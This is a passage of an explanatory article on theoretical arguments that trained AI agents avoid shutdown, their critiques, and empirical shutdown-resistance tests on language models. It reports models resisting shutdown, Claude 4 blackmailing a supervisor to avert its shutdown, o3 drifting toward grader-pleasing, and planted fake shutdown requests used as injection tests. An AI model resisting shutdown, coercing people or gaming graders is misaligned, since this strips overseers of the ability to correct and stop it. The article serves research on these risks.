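| 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 20, 1, 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| −1, −2, −3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, avoiding shutdown is better in all six assignments, compared with four of the six when the agent received T's reward forever. Even if T has the reward of 2, shutdown is worth 1.8, while the state with a reward of 1 is worth 9.

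Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 meet the bound of two thirds exactly. When T has the 1, the agent can earn nothing elsewhere, so it shuts down. Rewards of 20, 1 and 0 also give two thirds, because 20 outweighs a lifetime of ones. The bound is therefore the best possible for this environment, but goals come close to it only if one outcome matters far more than the others. With rewards of 10, 1 and 0, avoiding shutdown is strictly better in four of the six assignments and the other two are ties, so excluding ties raises the share from two thirds to all.

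The last row shows why the rewards must be nonnegative. If every state has a negative reward, an agent that stays on receives one at every step, while an agent that shuts down receives only one. Shutdown is better even when T has the worst reward, since a reward of −3 received once is worth −2.7 and a reward of −1 received forever is worth −9. The proof fails at the step from V r(S) to r(S), because multiplying a negative number by V makes it smaller.

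Adding 3 to each of these rewards turns −1, −2 and −3 into 2, 1 and 0, and all six assignments then favour avoiding shutdown, whereas none did before. In an environment that never ends, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. Training in such an environment therefore couldn't show whether the agent's rewards are positive or negative, even though its choice about shutdown would depend on this.

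### From a share of goals to a probability

To turn a share of goals into a probability that a trained agent will avoid shutdown, Krakovna and Kramár assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. Thorstad notes that "equally likely" needs a more precise definition if there are infinitely many possible reward functions, as there are when rewards can be any nonnegative numbers. One solution Thorstad suggests is to limit and round the rewards so that only finitely many functions remain. The counting itself is unaffected because each orbit is finite either way.

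The proof also works without a uniform choice of goals. It compares each goal that favours shutdown only with the n goals that result from the swaps, so each of these only has to be at least as likely as the original. A weaker version holds even if training prefers goals that favour shutdown. If each swapped goal is at least a tenth as likely as the goal it came from, the odds of avoiding shutdown are at least n to 10. Again leaving out ties, this guarantees a probability of only one sixth with two suitable recurrent states, but about 91% with 99. A large number of alternatives can therefore outweigh a moderate preference for shutdown, but a strong enough preference would defeat the argument.

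### The assumptions

At the end of the paper, Krakovna and Kramár list six simplifying assumptions and call for work on relaxing them and on how likely they are to hold:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- The goal is a random choice from the training-compatible goal set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are nonnegative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The new situation differs greatly from training, in that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new state.

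The last assumption is stronger than the proof requires. If the agent could return to some of the training states, their rewards would have to stay fixed, so they could not be swapped. But swapping T's reward with that of an unvisited recurrent state would still reverse the choice, by the same inequalities. The number n would then include only the unvisited recurrent states.

The proof also assumes, without listing it, that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in the new state. The paper describes the agent's policy as optimal on the training data, but the new state is outside that data. An agent could have a goal that favours avoiding shutdown and still shut down because it does not understand its new surroundings. Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem covers many decision rules that are not optimal, but the 2023 proof relies on comparing the returns of policies to show that swaps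 reverse the agent's choice, so it covers only agents that choose the policy with the higher return.

### What changed from Turner's theorems

The 2021 theorems by Turner and colleagues cover all reward functions over the states of an environment. Krakovna and Kramár exclude those that conflict with the training behaviour and show that most of the rest still favour avoiding shutdown. They assume that training places no constraints on the rewards in the new situation, so the count there works much as before.

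Krakovna and Kramár also change how shutdown is rewarded. In the 2021 paper, a terminal state leads back to itself, so an agent that prefers being shut down collects that state's reward forever. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state T and another state may then not make the agent avoid shutdown if the other state is farther away. Suppose γ is 0.9, T has a reward of 2, and a state two steps away, where the agent can stay, has a reward of 1.9. If T gives its reward at every step, shutting down is worth 18 and going to the other state about 15.4. After the swap, the values are 17.1 and 16.2, so shutdown is still better. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring one set of options to contain a copy of the other, or by considering agents that maximize average reward, for which delays don't matter.

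Both approaches depend on modelling shutdown as a single state. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad concludes that either designers could remove the threat by offering agents a Dreamland, or agents would value all its states about equally, in which case counting states would predict their behaviour poorly. The same objection applies to the 2023 argument, because a Dreamland with enough easily reachable recurrent states would reverse that argument's count as well.

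The 2023 proof is simpler because the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, so the proof needs no matching sets of options and works for any γ above the threshold. However, it has to assume that rewards are nonnegative. If the shutdown state gives its reward forever, avoiding shutdown is optimal in four of the six assignments of the rewards −1, −2 and −3, just as it is with 2, 1 and 0. If the shutdown state gives its reward once, avoiding shutdown is optimal in none of the six assignments of the negative rewards.

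## Whether real trained systems meet the assumptions

### Learning a goal

In comments on the post in 2023, Turner argued that real training does not produce the kind of goals the proof assumes. A training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, reinforcing whatever computations led to that reward. Turner saw no reason why the network should also come to contain its own reward function and maximize the discounted total. He objected to using reward functions to represent goals because this encourages researchers to assume that agents will try to get reward. He took much of the blame for this usage. He wrote that he regretted the thousands of hours he had put into his power-seeking theorems and sometimes imagined retracting one or both papers.

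Krakovna agreed that the assumption was strong and might not hold, but she knew of no better formal way to represent goals. Another commenter defended the argument, arguing that an agent can act optimally for a reward function even if no part of its network computes that function, just as a moving object keeps its momentum even if someone has labelled it with the wrong figure. Krakovna agreed that an internal representation of the reward function was "not load-bearing" for the claim. She had used "goal" more loosely to mean something like an implicit representation of features or concepts that the agent favours.

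This defence is sound, since the proof uses only the agent's choices. But it means that assuming the agent has a goal rules out almost nothing, because any behaviour is optimal for some reward function. For example, if every state has a reward of zero, every policy is optimal. The prediction about shutdown then depends almost entirely on the other assumption about goals, that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the training-compatible set. Turner argued in his reply that one can nearly always find a reward function that explains an agent's behaviour afterwards, so the assumption that the agent has a goal should be judged by how well it predicts behaviour in advance.

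The disagreement also extended to Krakovna's talk on alignment paradigms, where she had summarized Turner's 2021 paper in one sentence but cited the 2022 paper instead. She apologized for misrepresenting his work. She still found the theorems valuable for persuading machine-learning researchers that instrumental convergence is real. She had shown the 2021 paper to the reinforcement-learning researcher David Silver when he proposed alignment ideas that her team expected to fail because of instrumental convergence.

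### The maze agent

Turner's test case was an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Before seeing how the agent behaved when the cheese was elsewhere, Turner predicted that it would tend to go to the top right and search for cheese more strongly once there. He based this on the idea that agents develop motivations related to obvious correlates of past reward. The prediction was largely correct.

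This would be very unlikely if the agent's goal were drawn evenly from the training-compatible set. Suppose a new maze has 100 squares where the agent could settle, 25 of them in the top-right block, and every way of distributing the rewards over the squares is equally likely. The best square is then in the block a quarter of the time. If the rewards in different mazes are independent, the chance that a goal leads the agent to the block in all of ten new mazes is about one in a million.

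Krakovna agreed that the training-compatible set cannot predict how an agent generalizes. She claimed that it can still predict power-seeking, because most goals in the set have that in common. In the example, nearly all the goals that would send the agent to some other square also give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Turner accepted that power-seeking was predictive if the assumptions held, but objected that the maze results made them less probable, which weakened the argument. He still thought power-seeking reasonably likely for other reasons.

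If training favours some goals over others, whether the agent has a reason to stay on depends on the favoured goals. In the maze, it does have a reason, because an agent that wants to reach the cheese or the corner has to stay on until it gets there. This conclusion comes from looking at those two goals, and counting all the possible goals adds no further support.

Turner's account, shard theory, describes a network as a set of motivations whose influence depends on the context. Krakovna guessed that her argument would still hold under this account. A CoinRun agent might learn both "get the coin" and "move right" and pursue either depending on the situation, and a random choice of goal would cover this case. The training-compatible set might have to include goals for which the agent's training behaviour is not quite optimal, but she thought this would not undermine the argument as long as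 permuting the rewards of unvisited states still produced members of the set.

That is enough for the counting, but the proof also compares whole routes, such as going to a recurrent state and returning to it indefinitely, under a single goal. Turner's team weakly suspected that the maze agent's priorities changed with its location. Such an agent might set out for a distant state and stop pursuing it on the way. The team also acknowledged that a simple utility function might explain the agent's behaviour. Krakovna complained that shard theory was too vague to test against her argument because it had no precise definition of a motivation.

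### The even draw

Thorstad objects that the even draw treats unvisited states as if training had taught the agent nothing about them. In his example, a person who has never come across an unattended pet albino snake will still walk away from it, having learned not to steal. Under an even draw, for every goal that favours walking away there is an equally likely goal that favours stealing, so the chance of walking away is at most one half. That chance falls further if the agent could also kill the snake or use it to scare children. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems instead learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. An agent could likewise learn to honour shutdown requests and apply this to a request unlike any it has met.

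In the paper on Turner's theorems, Thorstad makes a related objection to the swaps. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have ended up with the two values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options makes more swaps possible, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit a crime.

Thorstad's objection shows that training constrains behaviour in new situations, but this constraint does not necessarily favour shutdown. The CoinRun agent, for example, had learned to move right and kept doing so in new levels. Thorstad grants that current training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more would be worthwhile.

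An uneven draw weakens the guarantee. If training makes each goal that favours shutdown k times as likely as each of the n goals produced from it by swaps, the odds of avoiding shutdown are at least n to k. Leaving out ties, the guaranteed probability is therefore

n/(n + k)

With k at 1, this is the original bound. The table gives the guaranteed minimum for other values.

| Suitable alternatives to shutdown (n) | k = 1 | k = 9 | k = 99 |
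|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 2.9% |
| 99 | 99% | 91.7% | 50% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 91.0% |

More alternatives raise the guaranteed minimum only if k stays the same as n grows. Suppose instead that the agent has learned to accept shutdown with 90% probability, whatever its other options. The remaining 10% is spread over the alternatives, so each swapped goal becomes less likely as the number of alternatives grows. Then k is 9n, and the bound is n/(n + 9n), or 10%, whether the agent has three alternatives or a thousand. Thorstad's examples are of this second kind. The theorem gives no way to tell which kind a real agent is, because that depends on how training works.

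Research on reward-seeking gives some evidence about which goals training favours. In an experiment Rogero describes, OpenAI's o3 model increasingly sided with its grader as reinforcement learning continued. The even draw does not allow for such a trend. What the trend implies for shutdown is less clear. An agent that only wants a high score on its current task loses nothing by shutting down once it has the score, but an agent that wants high scores far into the future has good reason to stay on. *Fitness-Seekers*, a Redwood Research post on reward-seeking and similar motives, speculates that agents that look further ahead might act like systems that scheme for power, because they expect future AIs to take over and reward them for having helped.

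### Small changes of environment

Krakovna and Kramár assume that the new situation has nothing in common with training. Krakovna later studied the opposite case, in which an agent that accepts shutdown moves to a slightly different environment. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) model shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent still accepts shutdown after small changes to its environment.

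One of their results is about agents that act almost optimally for a known reward function. It needs a measure of how similar two states are. Two states are close if each action brings similar rewards in both and leads on to states that are themselves close. When actions have certain outcomes, the distance between states s and t is the largest value, over all actions, of

c × (difference in reward) + (1 − c) × (distance between the next states)

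where c is a weight between 0 and 1. Two environments are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other.

Suppose in the original environment, every policy whose return is within ε of the best reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps, provided no other state closely resembles a safe state.

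The proviso is necessary because of what the paper calls "playing dead". In the counterexample, every action that used to lead to shutdown now leads to a state that resembles it, where at each step the agent can choose an action with a tiny chance of escape. If the chance is one in a thousand, the agent stays there for about a thousand steps on average before becoming active again. The environment has barely changed by the measure above, yet the agent never truly shuts down. Gunter and colleagues compare this to digital organisms that learned to play dead in evolution experiments.

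Their other result covers agents whose policy is fixed, including language models. Here a state is the model's internal representation of its input, together with facts about the world that the model cannot see. The result limits how fast the probability of eventual shutdown can fall as the environment changes. In the simplest case, where the agent has the same chance p of entering a single safe state at every step, the fall per unit of change is less than

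(1/p) × (1 + 1/p)

for small enough changes. This is 110 when p is 10% and 10,100 when p is 1%. In the second case, a change of only 0.00001 could reduce the probability of shutdown by up to about ten percentage points.

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to be useful. More capable models may also represent tests and real use more differently, which makes the two environments less similar in the theorem's sense. An agent counts as safe if it eventually shuts down, even if it resists for a long time first. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step would therefore make any agent count as safe, because it would shut down within a million steps on average.

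These results are compatible with the 2023 argument. The results for nearly optimal agents require similar environments to have similar rewards, whereas the 2023 argument does not constrain the rewards of new states. The 2024 theorem also requires knowing the reward function the agent is optimizing. In CoinRun, the designers knew the reward they had used in training but not the goal the agent had learned, so the theorem would not have helped them.

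### Shutdown tests on language models

Krakovna told Turner that the 2023 post assumed standard reinforcement learning and was not meant to cover language models, although some version of the result might hold for fine-tuned ones. Turner at first saw nothing in the assumptions that excluded language models. He later accepted one reason to exclude them, which is that fine-tuning penalizes a model for moving too far from its original behaviour and the proof includes no such penalty.

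In a retrospective on developments in 2023, Krakovna wrote that the best language models seemed "surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of capability". A consequentialist system chooses its actions for their outcomes, as the agent in the proof does. She still expected language models to be one of the safest routes to AGI in this respect. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that later models can pursue an outcome much more persistently. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she said that misaligned power-seeking was her central threat model and that her view of AI risk was based about 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples.

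Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose results Thorstad reports, ran the most detailed early test. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would trigger a script to shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

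An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% of runs for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction made clear that shutdown mattered more than the current task, but in only 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that clearer instructions could eliminate resistance to shutdown in three leading models. Explaining that the model could comply by continuing to request the next task was enough. Giving the reason for the shutdown also worked, even though the reason was that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model trying to survive should have resisted more after being told this. This suggests that the models had resisted because they were trying to finish the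 task or had misunderstood what to do.

Thorstad also describes contrary evidence from an Anthropic experiment. Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Newer models mostly stop when asked. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and had seven models continue from there. The recordings came from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. The study used 50 recordings from each source, six versions of the request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request was from a trusted operator. They failed to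 comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check. In some of these, they planted a fake request in a file or query result that the model read during its task. A model should ignore such a request. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
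|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A high rate of non-compliance can therefore reflect caution about who is giving the order. Qwen and Fable 5 often ignored unsigned requests, but they almost never fell for fake ones. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason models gave for not complying was doubt about the request, at 38.6% of cases.

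On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so suspicion does not explain every failure. Some of these models tried to finish their work first. Others treated the request as a deadline. After a warning about its token budget, for example, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In all three sets of recordings, models were most likely to comply when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This fits the view that they failed to comply mainly because they were trying to complete the task, since cancelling it removes the reason to continue.

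### Goals from the prompt and goals from training

If all of Krakovna and Kramár's assumptions held for these models, and each model had just three suitable alternatives to shutdown, they would avoid it at least 75% of the time, ignoring ties. The rates in *ShutdownMod* are far lower, so at least one assumption fails for these models in these settings, though the tests can't identify which. The even draw is an obvious candidate, because developers train models to follow instructions. The situations are also not entirely new to the models, which have seen a lot of programming work and many requests to stop.

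The theorem is conditional, so no test of this kind could refute it. High rates of resistance wouldn't confirm that its assumptions hold either. Schlatter and colleagues' models had a simpler reason to continue, because the prompt had told them to solve the problems. The theorem is about goals that an agent acquires in training, and Biyani and colleagues note that their tests cover only goals given in the prompt. A model with a misaligned goal from training might resist more, or it might comply because it recognizes the test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The benchmark tests scored about 0.95 or higher on average. The SWE-chat tests scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use.

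A model could also prevent a shutdown request from arriving, for example by manipulating its operator, and *ShutdownMod* would count it as fully compliant. Biyani and colleagues suggest giving models a chance to influence whether the request is sent, and testing models that researchers have trained to have misaligned goals. Tests on these models would come closer to the case that Krakovna and Kramár describe, because the researchers would know which goal the training had produced and could see whether it led the model to avoid shutdown.
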